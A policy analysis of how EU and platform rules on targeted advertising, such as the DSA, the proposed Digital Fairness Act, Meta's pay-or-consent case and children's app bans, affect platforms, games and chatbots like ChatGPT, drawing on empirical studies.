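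The gaps of more than 80 points are too large to be explained by the AI model's errors, since it misclassifies about one video in ten. The audit is therefore strong evidence that TikTok can match commercial videos to a minor's interests, but a weak basis for estimating how often this happens across Europe. Researchers at the FAccT conference, which gave the paper a best paper award, asked whether four interests were enough and how far the AI model's classifications could be trusted.

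### Ways around the ban

Advertisers may also be able to reach minors through the formal advertising system. *Ads and Kids*, an investigation by Reset, which tests platforms' compliance with the DSA, examined the advertising tools of Google, Meta and TikTok. Google and Meta didn't let advertisers select users aged 13 to 17. TikTok still listed that age group as an option in several EU countries, although Reset could not tell whether TikTok would deliver ads targeted at that group.

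An advertiser can use people's interests as a substitute for their age. On Google, Reset could select people who had searched for the children's series *Paw Patrol* and were classed by Google as "not a parent". This group presumably includes some children, but also aunts, uncles and teachers looking for a present.

Uploaded lists are more precise. An advertiser can buy gamers' phone advertising IDs from a data broker and ask a platform to find the same people. This could reach a 14-year-old who told the platform she was 20, because the broker may have her real age on file. OpenAI also accepts uploaded lists for ChatGPT ads, so a list could include a teenager whom its age checks missed.

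Reset also set up a YouTube account for a 16-year-old, with personalised ads turned off, and used it to watch gaming videos and teenage influencers. Ten of the 15 ads, including ones for solar panels and a business fuel card, were strongly connected to what other people at the same internet address had been doing. When the researchers used a different internet address and no account, the connection mostly disappeared. Whether such targeting is legal depends on whether Google used the teenager's personal data or only her household's, and on whether the two can be separated.

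Most of Reset's findings concern the options advertisers could select, not the ads minors received. They show inspectors where to look, but not how many companies use these methods.

The European Commission doesn't appear to have announced a case based on Article 28(2). Its proceedings against TikTok concern other duties, including those on addictive design. The ban on using sensitive data has had at least one visible effect. In 2024, after campaigners complained and the Commission asked questions, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people based on the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, which could reveal their religion or politics.

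The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the DSA has so far not made it clearer how well large platforms prevent harm from their advertising. The small number of cases is therefore weak evidence that companies comply.

### Whether the ban changed the feed

Nobody ran the TikTok audit before the ban or in a country without such a ban, so it can't show that the ban reduced the number of formal ads. If the ban did reduce them, it changed what TikTok sells to advertisers but not how TikTok chooses videos. Commercial videos matched minors' interests in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for adults. If TikTok had stopped selecting videos for minors by their interests, the figure for minors should have been lower than the figure for adults.

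The audit didn't measure the recommender's optimisation target directly. TikTok could have reduced the weight it gives to minors' viewing time and still have shown them videos on their favourite topics. But the ban gives TikTok little reason to reduce that weight. If minors account for a tenth of all viewing, and ads shown to them earn half as much per hour without profiling, the average income from an hour of viewing falls by only 5%. Even if minors brought in nothing, nine tenths of the income would remain, and a company that uses one recommender for everybody would still want to keep people watching.

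Solarova and colleagues propose extending the ban to all commercial content, including influencer marketing. They also want platforms to find and label such content themselves, and independent auditors to test the results with simulated accounts. TikTok would then have to remove commercial videos from minors' feeds or choose them without regard to the minors' interests, so the revenue rule would in effect become a technical rule about how a recommender works.

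That extension would be hard to apply to videos that are only partly commercial. A creator might give useful advice about acne for four minutes and then mention a discount code. Forbidding TikTok to recommend the video to a boy who watches acne videos would protect him from the code, but he would also lose the advice.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

A standalone chatbot is probably not an online platform, because it writes a private answer for one person instead of disseminating users' posts to the public. A companion app with a public library of user-made characters may be a platform for that part of its service, but the DSA can treat the other parts differently. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that Snapchat's designation as a very large platform concerned its social network and not its private messages.

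The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. About 159 million people in the EU used its search function each month, above the threshold of 45 million. According to Constantin, the Commission avoided calling ChatGPT a platform. Platforms enjoy some protection from liability for what their users post, and the Commission didn't want to give OpenAI similar protection for answers that ChatGPT writes itself.

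This choice seems to have left a gap in the advertising rules. Constantin points out that the ban on using sensitive data applies only to platforms. Article 28(2), the ban on profiling minors, also names only platforms, although Solarova and colleagues describe it as covering very large search engines too. OpenAI's policy of not showing ads to users it believes are under 18 therefore remains mostly voluntary under the DSA.

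The designation still brings new duties from January 2027. OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that this assessment must include the advertising system. OpenAI must also publish a searchable record of its ads and give approved researchers access to data. The record will include each ad's advertiser, its targeting criteria and the number of people it reached, so outsiders could look for ads aimed at students or gamers.

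It is less certain how far these duties extend beyond search. A user can talk to ChatGPT about a break-up for an hour without it searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its assessment. If the Commission agrees, it could press OpenAI to change how it advertises around such conversations. But the Commission would first have to show that they pose a systemic risk, whereas it can enforce Article 28(2) against a platform without proving harm.

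### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

Article 12 of the DFA would largely close this gap. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban ads based on profiling when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. It would also ban using sensitive data to profile people of any age for ads. Online platforms would remain under the DSA's rules, while the new ban would cover other companies that deal with consumers, apparently including OpenAI, game developers and online shops.

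In February 2026, CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* recommended the same extension for minors, to remove an "unlevel playing field". The argument is reasonable, since a 15-year-old is no less impressionable in a game than on TikTok. The extension would also suit the platforms, which already have to obey such a ban while some of their competitors don't.

The proposal leaves the main problem found in the TikTok audit largely unsolved. Under Article 11, influencers would have to mark each commercial post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and the companies that hire them would have to ensure that they do. More teenagers would see a label, but TikTok's recommender, not the influencer, determines which teenagers see the post, and Article 12 exempts platforms that the DSA already covers. Unless legislators also change the DSA's definition of an advertisement,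 TikTok could keep showing girls labelled lipstick videos based on their interests.

The Commission also dropped a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in its impact assessment. Article 12 protects adults only from profiling with sensitive data, which leaves out much of what people confide in a chatbot. Sensitive data includes health conditions such as depression, but usually not loneliness, a recent divorce or money trouble. A company could still use such non-sensitive details to choose ads for an adult, unless another part of the DFA forbids it.

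In *Eine verpasste Chance* (2026), the journalist Ingo Dachwitz criticises the proposal for leaving tracking and the trade in personal data untouched. Advertising companies have sorted people into specific categories, such as "Moms who shop like crazy" and gambling addiction. Article 12 would stop a game company from using such data to choose ads for players it knows are children, but it would not stop brokers from collecting the data. Dachwitz wants a separate law on digital advertising.

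Like the DSA, Article 12 doesn't require companies to collect more data to find out who is a minor. It leaves age checks to the proposed KIDS Act, so its practical effect will depend on that law. If the Parliament and the member states adopt the DFA, companies will have a year before it applies. The Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

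### Ads that match the conversation

The most important uncertainty for chatbots is whether the ban would cover contextual ads, which are chosen only from the current conversation. The GDPR's definition of profiling doesn't require a company to store data, so some of these ads may count as profiled.

If a 15-year-old asks about running shoes and sees an ad for them, the company can argue that it matched the ad to her question without evaluating anything about her. That argument is much weaker if she writes that she hates her skin and sees an ad for an acne cream. The company's software has used her words to infer something about her health and what she might buy. This fits the definition of profiling well, even if the company deletes the inference immediately.

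Whether choosing an ad based on a chat message counts as profiling also matters for adults, because of the rule on sensitive data. Someone who tells ChatGPT that his HIV medication makes him feel sick has revealed information about his health. If choosing an ad based on that message counts as profiling, Article 12 would forbid it at any age. Otherwise, the company could use the message for advertising without violating Article 12, although the GDPR separately restricts the use of health data.

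The table assumes that the company knows it is dealing with a 15-year-old:

| What the 15-year-old sees | DSA, in force | DFA Article 12, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Profiled ad that a company pays TikTok to show | Banned | Remains banned under the DSA |
| Influencer's post that TikTok recommends because of her interests | Allowed | Apparently still allowed |
| Profiled ad in ChatGPT | Probably allowed | Banned |
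| Ad for shoes after she asks a chatbot about shoes | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Ad for acne cream after she tells a chatbot she hates her skin | Probably allowed | Unclear, but arguably banned |

The Parliament and the member states could state in Article 12 that inferring a person's characteristics from a single conversation counts as profiling. Otherwise, companies will probably describe all ads based on a conversation as contextual until a court disagrees. Lawmakers could still expressly allow ads for a product the user has asked about, much as California does for children in SB 1119.

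## Bans on targeted advertising and loot boxes in apps, videos and games

Unlike the TikTok audit, studies of three other restrictions on targeted advertising compare what happened before and after the change. Developers released about a third fewer new games after Google banned targeted advertising in children's Android apps in 2019. Children's channels on YouTube cut their output by 18% after the site limited targeted advertising on children's videos in 2020. Apple's 2021 limits on tracking were weaker and barely changed how apps charge their users.

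Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal in 2018, but most of the highest-earning iPhone games in the country kept selling them.

These studies are good evidence of what happened to the supply of apps, videos and games, but hardly any measured whether the makers of the remaining products tried less hard to keep people playing or watching.

### Google's ban in children's games

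In May 2019 Google gave developers three months to stop showing children under 13 ads targeted using their profiles. Developers could still show children other ads, but only from networks that Google had certified. The ban was stricter than COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, which allows such targeting if a parent consents.

In *Ban Targeted Advertising?* (2024), Kircher and Foerderer compared games rated for ages 10 and up, which had to comply, with games rated 13 and up, which did not. They matched 2,917 games in each group by genre, popularity, price and other features, and followed them from June 2018 to March 2020. To study new releases, they compared 198 developers who had at least one affected game with 198 who had none.

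| Outcome | Baseline | Change after the ban | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game gets new features in a given month | 4.8% | −0.8 points | −16.7% |
| Game disappears from the store by March 2020 | 24.7% | +2.7 points | +10.9% |
| Developer releases a new game in a given month | 27.0% | −9.8 points | −36.3% |

Feature updates fell by 29% for games that had collected data identifying their users, with no clear fall for other games. The most likely cause is lost advertising income, although the researchers could not observe that income.

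The losses fell mainly on developers whose games were all subject to the ban. They cut feature updates by 35%, and young firms cut them by 33%. The most popular tenth of games received more updates than before, perhaps because their developers could sell extras or because competitors had given up.

Developers with both affected and unaffected games moved some of their work to the unaffected ones. This complicates the comparison, because moving an update from a game for ten-year-olds to one for teenagers widens the gap between the groups without reducing the total number of updates. With four other comparison groups, the estimated fall in feature updates ranged from 10% to 33%, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

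Kircher and Foerderer estimate that the ban reduced the number of new games in the store by 65,712 a year, but they extrapolated this figure from 396 developers to more than 54,000. Their estimate of lost feature updates is much smaller, at 1,685 over ten months among 121,136 children's games, or one for every 72 games.

Hui and colleagues found that developers also raised the prices of children's apps after the ban, so some families paid more. But Kircher and Foerderer report in *Effects of Banning Targeted Advertising* that developers told them switching to a paid model is often not feasible.

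Some developers apparently turned to rewarded video ads instead, which players watch in exchange for something in the game, such as an extra life. This is the study's best hint of a change in design, and it isn't reassuring, because developers who earn money when players want another life have a reason to make them run out of lives, though nobody checked whether developers did this.

The ban seems to have worked as a privacy measure. Fewer games requested access to the phone's identity, and fewer connected to advertising networks that Google had not certified.

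The Technical University of Munich's press release, *Spectrum of apps shrinks after ban on personalized ads* (2023), adds that the researchers expect a similar drop if a ban covers apps for adults. But in the paper they warn that the findings may not apply beyond children's games. The warning seems wiser, because adults have their own money and can pay for an app they like.

### YouTube's limits on children's videos

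In September 2019 YouTube's parent company agreed to pay $170 million to settle the FTC's allegation that YouTube had collected children's data for advertising without their parents' consent. Since January 2020, YouTube has shown only contextual ads on videos made for children. It also switched off features that relied on viewers' data, such as personalised recommendations, playlists and alerts about new videos. According to Collins's *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*, some of the settlement's terms went further than COPPA.

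*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared 697 popular American channels that made only children's videos with 3,772 that made none. The published version reports that the children's channels produced 18% fewer videos after the change. The share of original material fell by 9%. A channel can save money, for example, by stitching old songs into a new compilation. The share of videos with captions written by a person fell by 28%, and viewers' ratings fell by 9%.

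In the working paper, 17.5% of the children's channels published nothing in 2020, compared with 5.1% of the channels without children's videos. The smallest quarter of children's channels cut their output by 24% and the largest quarter by 11%. Among channels that had made both kinds of video, 36% stopped labelling any as made for children. Some may have changed little more than the label, since a video for twelve-year-olds is much like one for thirteen-year-olds.

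Creators' income seems to have fallen much more than their output. One creator's ad prices dropped 73%, and others who had switched off personalised ads as a test lost 60–90% of their ad revenue. Johnson and colleagues suggest several reasons why most creators carried on. Some had sponsors or sold merchandise, and some earned money from the separate YouTube Kids app, which had never used personalised ads. If sponsors made up part of the loss, the ban moved some advertising from labelled slots into the videos themselves, where the TikTok audit found most of the commercial content that teenagers saw.

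Views of the children's channels fell by 20%, the closest any of these studies comes to measuring engagement. YouTube removed the personalised ads and the engagement features on the same day, so Johnson and colleagues cannot separate their effects. The loss of recommendations and alerts seems the more direct explanation for much of the fall, especially as the largest channels, which depend less on recommendations, had no significant drop in views. If so, the result is better evidence for technical rules than for revenue rules. The study also measured views of these channels rather than how much children watched overall. Children may have switched to videos for teenagers, so the fall might not be a success even for someone who thinks they watch too much YouTube.

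### Apple's limits on tracking

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app cannot read the identifier advertisers had used to recognise the phone. The share of American users advertisers could track fell from about 73% to 18%, according to an estimate cited by the trade publication PPC Land.

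Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy appears to have led few developers to start charging for apps, although many people expected it to. An early version of Reinhold Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* found a small move towards charging and concluded that the policy "brings back paid apps". The revised version of July 2026 gives that conclusion much less support, PPC Land reports. Kesler compared about 584,000 iPhone apps with 901,000 apps on Google's store during 2021 and found that the policy raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in 10,000. During the year, 1,535 iPhone apps introduced a price and 1,340 dropped theirs.

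The share of apps with in-app purchases rose by 0.104 points, but this estimate is less reliable because the two stores' trends already differed before the policy. Developers don't seem to have shown more ads to make up for lower prices, since the share of user reviews mentioning ads did not keep rising.

Data collection changed more. Among iPhone apps that survived until 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data linked to an identified user rose from 10% to 24%. Part of this rise is probably due to better reporting, because many apps had not yet filled in Apple's privacy labels in 2021. But newer apps also disclose collecting more of this data than older ones, especially names and email addresses. Companies can use these details to recognise people without Apple's identifier, so some developers may have replaced the forbidden method of profiling but kept the same revenue model.

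In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) studied the software kits that developers build into their apps. Compared with similar apps on Google's store, iPhone apps lost about one advertising kit for every 11 apps and gained one payment kit for every 91, with larger changes among the top apps. Fewer new apps appeared at first, but the number soon recovered, and Cheyre and colleagues conclude that developers adapted instead of leaving.

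Cheyre and colleagues are more optimistic than Kircher and Foerderer partly because they judge the size of an effect differently. After Apple's change, the chance that an app received an update in a given month fell by 0.7 percentage points, close to the 0.8-point fall in feature updates after Google's ban. Kircher and Foerderer divide the fall after Google's ban by the baseline and get 17%. Cheyre and colleagues divide the fall after Apple's change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies, and call any result below 0.3 trivial. By that standard, the fall in feature updates after Google's ban would also be trivial, at about 0.05. Even the loss of new games would be trivial, at between 0.2 and 0.3.

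The percentage is more useful for judging supply, because updates are rare and a large share of them could disappear without the second measure reaching 0.3. Updates fell by roughly 10% after Apple's change, which is noticeable but far from the collapse that advertising companies had predicted.

The difference in new releases is real, and the rules probably explain much of it. Apple still let developers track users who agreed to it and collect data in other ways, while Google removed ads based on player profiles from games whose players had little money of their own.

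### Belgium's loot boxes

A loot box is a virtual package in a game that a player buys at a fixed price without knowing which random reward is inside. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing a particular costume. A player who keeps buying until the costume appears will spend $200 on average, but 37% of players who spend $200 will still not have it.

Developers can remove banner ads without changing the game itself, but removing loot boxes also removes the gamble. A ban on selling loot boxes therefore regulates both how a game makes money and how it is designed.

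Belgium's Gaming Commission concluded in 2018 that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law, and it threatened criminal prosecution of companies that sold them without a licence. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling them there, and Activision Blizzard withheld a game that relied on them, according to MCV's *Belgium isn't enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*.

In 2022 Leon Xiao examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still sold loot boxes for real money despite the ban (Xiao (2023), in *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work*). The justice minister accepted the results. The study was unusually careful because Xiao committed to the method before collecting any data, as Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"* confirms.

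The figure may overstate how many games broke the rule overall, because games that remove loot boxes earn less and may drop out of the top 100. But an inspector would check the top 100 games first, so the regulator had evidently done very little checking.

Xiao argues in *Breaking Ban* (2023) that other countries should not copy a blanket ban and should consider less restrictive rules. The paper's survey is strong evidence for the narrower conclusion that companies ignore a ban when nobody enforces it, but it can't show how an enforced ban would change games.

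### The EU's proposed limits

In November 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to address loot boxes and in-app currencies in the Digital Fairness Act, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. The Commission's proposal covers both, and Petrov (2026) gives the details in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*.

Companies could not sell loot boxes to players under 18 if the game was directed at minors or the company knew with reasonable certainty that the player was one. They also could not sell these players advantages that help them win or progress. Virtual currencies would be off until a parent approved them. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but companies would have to show the odds and let players switch the boxes off.

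Games would also have to show players of all ages the real-money price of anything sold in virtual currency, ignoring bulk discounts. If 1,000 coins cost €10 and 5,000 cost €40, a costume priced at 1,000 coins would have to be labelled €10, even though the larger pack works out at €8 per 1,000 coins.

The proposal also covers some of the substitutes that companies turned to after earlier bans. A developer who can no longer sell loot boxes might sell a sword that used to come in one for a fixed price, or make a level so difficult that children pay to skip it. The ban on paid advantages would prevent both. Children's games could still earn money from upfront prices, subscriptions, costumes and contextual ads, including rewarded videos.

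Two industry associations called the limits "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026). The president of King, which makes *Candy Crush Saga*, warned of "dramatic consequences" for Europe's more than 1,000 mobile studios (Mobilegamer.biz, *Supercell and King bosses warn EU's Digital Fairness Act could hurt players*, 2026).

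The associations say the proposal would in practice treat every game rated below 18 as directed at children. Since June 2026, Europe's rating system, PEGI, has given games with paid random items a rating of at least 16. If the associations are right, a game rated 16 could not sell loot boxes even to adults. They may be too pessimistic, because the draft treats a rating as only one piece of evidence of whom a game is for, alongside its marketing and account data. Legislators could settle this by stating how much weight a rating carries.

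### Bans by platforms and bans by states

Google and YouTube could enforce their own rules because they controlled distribution. Google removed three children's apps, which had 20 million downloads between them, for collecting children's personal data. YouTube used software to find children's videos that creators had not declared as made for children. Belgium's regulator, by contrast, would have had to prosecute game companies one by one, and many of them were abroad.

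A platform's control over distribution doesn't help enforce a ban if the platform is unwilling to use it. The games that were illegal in Belgium were for sale in Apple's store, and Apple usually takes a share of in-app purchases. In Britain, the games industry wrote its own loot box rules, and Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, found that companies broke those too.

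Google and YouTube, by contrast, acted under government pressure. YouTube's limits came from a settlement with the FTC, and Google announced its ban after the FTC began investigating children's apps in its app store. The most effective approach in these four cases was therefore for a regulator to press one company that could control thousands of others.

A company that runs an app platform may use its rules against competitors. France fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over the design of its tracking prompt, and Italy fined it another €98.6 million. The same risk would arise if Google restricted advertising in other companies' chatbots on Android while promoting its own assistant, Gemini.

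### Which results apply to AI products

Companion apps such as Chai and Talkie depend most on app stores, because people mainly use them on phones and pay through in-app purchases. The results from children's games suggest that if Apple or Google banned profiled ads in these apps, small, new companies would suffer most and the most popular apps might gain. Companion apps could replace the income more easily than children's games, since their users include adults and most already sell add-ons. But their developers would find it harder to respond to a ban by simply leaving an app as it is, because an old game can stay in the store at almost no cost, while every message to a companion adds to the developer's computing costs.

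One possible replacement for banner ads is a rewarded video, which users watch to unlock 20 more messages. The company would earn most when users badly want to continue, so stopping at an exciting point just before the limit could make a companion more profitable than banner ads did.

ChatGPT depends much less on app stores, because people can use it in a browser and OpenAI runs its own advertising system. A government that wanted to restrict ads in ChatGPT would be dealing with one large company, as the FTC did with YouTube, rather than hundreds of studios. But the fall in the number of YouTube videos is a poor guide to how ChatGPT's answers would change, because independent creators decided whether to make fewer videos, while OpenAI would decide how to change its own product.

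App store rules have even less effect on businesses that connect their own software directly to a model. If that software runs on a website or inside the company, no app store reviews it.

None of the studies recorded what developers were trying to maximise before and after a ban. Researchers mostly tracked games, videos, updates, prices and software kits, and even the loss of advertising income was largely inferred. On these measures, a children's game could lose its profiled ads, keep every notification and daily streak, and show a change only in income.

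De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps by saying goodbye to each one and counting how often it tried to make the user stay. If one app store bans profiled ads and another doesn't, researchers could repeat this test in both stores before and after the ban. They would need to choose apps that run separate versions for each store, because changes to a shared model would also affect the comparison group.

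## Rules that require an alternative to personalised advertising

Google banned profiled ads in children's games outright. A milder revenue rule lets a company keep its personalised ads as long as it also offers users an alternative. Legislators could require:

- a subscription, which may still carry ads, as ChatGPT's Go plan does;
- a version without ads, which the company may charge for or give away with tighter limits;
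- a free version that still has ads but uses less personal data to choose them.

No jurisdiction appears to have required an AI company to sell subscriptions. Such a law would change little today, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell them.

The EU has required Meta to offer a free version of Facebook and Instagram with less profiling, but it has not required this of a chatbot. Under pressure from the European Commission, Meta now lets users in the EU choose less personalised ads without paying. There is no public evidence that this changed anything in their feeds except the ads.

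### Meta's paid version

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from its services, or uses data from other companies' websites and apps for advertising. People who refuse must get a "less personalised but equivalent alternative". The Commission repeated this phrase when it opened its case against Meta (European Commission's *Commission decision opening proceedings pursuant to Article 20(1)* (2024)).

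Meta chose to offer a subscription, which the DMA doesn't require. In November 2023 it began selling ad-free access for €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone, according to The Star's *Meta to offer ad-free Facebook, Instagram subscriptions in Europe* (2023). Users who didn't pay had to consent to personalised ads to keep using Facebook or Instagram.

The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint, calling the price a "privacy fee". It calculated from Meta's accounts that an average European user brought in €62.88 a year, while the web subscription cost almost €120. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because the company's European figures include poorer countries outside the EU, and people who can afford a subscription are probably worth more to advertisers than the average user.

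In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on "consent or pay". It concluded that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent if users can only choose between personalised ads and a fee, Fortune (2024) reported. The board suggested adding a third option, advertising without tracking.

### The Commission's decision

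On 23 April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta had broken Article 5(2) between March and November 2024, and fined it €200 million. According to a Commission summary, the main reasons were that users had no equivalent, less personalised alternative and that Meta had much more power than they did.

According to Barczentewicz in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, if Meta lets anyone in the EU use Facebook for free, it can't charge people for refusing to have their data combined. The less personalised version is allowed to be worse only where this follows directly from using less data. Barczentewicz criticises the decision, partly because the Commission did not seriously examine how less personalised ads would affect small advertisers.

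Meta has appealed. Its main legal argument, which Lamb sets out in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025), is that the EU's highest court accepted in 2023 that a dominant company can obtain valid consent by offering a paid alternative. The Commission answers that the DMA adds a requirement of its own. Lamb also complains that Meta has to give its service away when nobody expects telephone companies to do the same. This complaint is less convincing, because Meta can still show ads to everyone who uses the free version.

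### The choices Meta has offered since

Meta cut its prices and added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024, before the decision. It changed the screens slightly in June 2025 and more substantially in January 2026.

| Version in the EU | Monthly price without ads (web / phone) | Free options | How users reach the less personalised ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | €9.99 / €12.99 | Personalised ads | Not available |
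| November 2024 | €5.99 / €7.99 | Personalised or less personalised ads | A later choice, which many users probably never saw |
| January 2026 | €5.99 / €7.99 | Personalised or less personalised ads | A compulsory choice after selecting ads |

Meta says its less personalised ads use people's age, gender and general location, and what they look at during the current session. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*, Meta estimated at a 2025 workshop that this was 12% of the data it uses for personalised ads. Users also have to sit through ad breaks, which pause their browsing.

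Barczentewicz thinks the Commission might accept these breaks as a permitted loss of quality, but BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) argues that having less data doesn't force Meta to interrupt anyone. BEUC seems right, since the breaks make up for lost income rather than missing data.

Meta has a strong reason to make this option unattractive. Lamb reports that less personalised ads lead to 70% fewer purchases and other actions advertisers want on Meta's own services. If Meta's income fell by the same proportion, it would lose about €44 a year for each average user who switched. The €200 million fine would then equal the yearly loss from about 4.5 million such users. A subscriber, by contrast, pays €72 a year on the web, more than the average user brought in from ads.

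In 2025, Meta announced a subscription in Britain at £2.99 a month on the web or £3.99 on a phone (SQ Magazine), a little over half the EU price. The DMA doesn't apply in Britain, so it doesn't oblige Meta to offer a free alternative there.

### Where the case stands

In December 2025, the European Commission acknowledged Meta's new screens in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* and said it would gather evidence on how many people used each option. It doesn't appear to have approved or rejected the screens since then, or to have imposed the daily penalties it can use to force compliance.

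Meta (2026) maintains in its March compliance report that it complies fully. In January 2027, some users who have chosen ads will get another prompt, which they won't be able to dismiss.

Consumer and privacy groups want Meta to do more. Check My Ads' *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), from three organisations, asks the Commission to make Meta put all the options on the first screen. It also asks for ads that use no personal data, because data from even one session can reveal a lot about a person.

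In November 2026 Meta introduced a shared login for Facebook, Instagram and Threads profiles that users had already linked. In *Meta forces users onto Meta Accounts with no opt-out offered*, Rijo (2026) points out that Meta's notice didn't explain what this meant for EU users' right to keep their data separate.

### How many people choose each option

Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published how many people pay, accept personalised ads or choose less personalised ones. The available figures come mostly from news websites that use the same "consent or pay" model.

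On those sites almost everybody consents. noyb's *Pay or Okay Report* (2025) collects industry figures of 99% to 99.9%, and says that often only one visitor in a thousand pays. It quotes Dirk Freitag, head of contentpass, which runs such systems, as saying that publishers' consent rates rise from 65–85% to 99%. Freitag wants to impress publishers and noyb wants to show that the consent isn't freely given, so both have reason to stress high rates. Facebook's rate could be lower, because people use Facebook far more often than a typical news site and may care more about avoiding its ads.

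noyb also commissioned an experiment, which it summarises in noyb's *‘Pay or Okay’ study*. Asked openly, about two in ten participants agreed to companies collecting and analysing their data. When they had to choose between consenting and paying, about nine in ten consented. They preferred a third option, ads without tracking, when they could have it. Participants didn't spend real money, so even fewer would probably pay in practice.

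Apple's tracking prompt also suggests that more people refuse when refusing is free and the option is on the first screen, since advertisers could track far fewer people after Apple introduced it. The prompt concerned tracking across other companies' apps, so Meta's users wouldn't necessarily refuse as often.

There are no comparable numbers for the effect of Meta's wording and defaults, but BEUC identifies several features that probably affect users' choices. In the 2024 version, users who chose ads saw an "all set" screen before they reached the choice between personalised and less personalised ads. BEUC considers it highly likely that the vast majority stopped there. Meta removed that screen in 2026, but it apparently carried over people's earlier settings, so most would find personalised ads already selected. In its text, Meta also warns users that less personalised ads will be less related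 to their interests, without describing the tracking behind personalised ones.

Any figure Meta eventually publishes for the take-up of less personalised ads will partly reflect how the screens present the choice. If each user who chose these ads brought in 70% less, Meta's advertising income would fall by 3.5% with 5% take-up and by 56% with 80% take-up.

### What happened to the feed

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Meta ranks posts differently for people who pay or who choose less personalised ads. Meta says in its compliance report that it continues to personalise everything except the ads, and that this avoids degrading the service.

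Ranking could still have changed in other ways. Meta earns no advertising income when a subscriber spends an extra half hour on Instagram, so it could give less weight to viewing time in that person's feed. Researchers could look for this with simulated accounts, as in the TikTok audit. They would give groups of accounts the same interests, randomly assign each group to one of Meta's options and compare the posts they see. Thirty web subscriptions for a month would cost about €180.

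The DMA gives Meta little reason to make its feed less absorbing for people who refuse tracking. The alternative it offers them must be equivalent, so Meta could be accused of punishing them if it made that change. A requirement meant to protect people from a worse product therefore also discourages the company from offering a different one. The DSA addresses the feed more directly by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling.

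### ChatGPT's ways to avoid ads

OpenAI's first American tests already included versions of all three alternatives, although no law required them. Users could pay $20 a month for the Plus plan, which has no ads, while the $8 Go plan has them (Windows Report's *You Can Avoid ChatGPT Ads on the Free Plan*). Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages, OpenAI said at the launch. People who kept the ads could adjust how much OpenAI personalised them, according to The Decoder.

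Accepting a lower message limit to avoid ads affects ChatGPT's heaviest free users most. If the daily limit falls from 20 messages to 10, a person who sends six a day loses nothing, but a person who sends 20 loses half their use. The lower limit might help someone who talks to ChatGPT too much, but it could also cut off a pupil in the middle of her homework.

OpenAI's free option goes further than Meta's in one way, because it removes the ads altogether. It would probably still fail the test the Commission applied to Meta, because its lower message limit makes up for lost income and doesn't follow directly from using less data. To pass, OpenAI would have to offer ads that are less personalised, with the same limits as the ordinary free plan.

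The Commission designated ChatGPT in August under the DSA, which doesn't require an alternative to personalised advertising. Even if Article 5(2) of the DMA applied, it mainly restricts combining data from different services. OpenAI could still choose ads based on what people type into ChatGPT, which is the most revealing data a chatbot company has. Barczentewicz suggests that even Meta might escape much of the rule by running entirely separate advertising systems for Facebook and Instagram.

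OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people turn ads off or change their ad settings. The price of avoiding ads is also hard to isolate, because Plus includes better models and higher limits. Upgrading from Go to Plus costs an extra $144 a year, while ChatGPT's pre-holiday advertising income came to about $1.80 a year per non-subscribing user. Legislators could require a cheaper plan that removes the ads and changes nothing else.

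### One model for everybody

Such a plan would change what people see beside the answers, but it might not change the answers if subscribers share a model with people who see ads. A company has good reason to use one model for several plans, because training is expensive and each version needs its own safety tests.

Suppose a change in training makes ChatGPT mention products more often. The change earns OpenAI one extra cent a month from each of 1.1 billion users who see ads, or $11 million. Assume for simplicity that none of the 100 million subscribers see ads. The change annoys them, and the resulting cancellations cost OpenAI an average of 5 cents a month per subscriber, or $5 million. OpenAI still gains $6 million a month, so it has a reason to keep the change for everybody.

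An alternative to personalised ads would remove that reason only if enough people chose it. If less personalised ads reduce the extra cent by 70%, the numbers are:

| What users of the ad-funded version switch to | How many must switch before the change stops paying |
|---|---|
| A paid plan without ads | 100 million |
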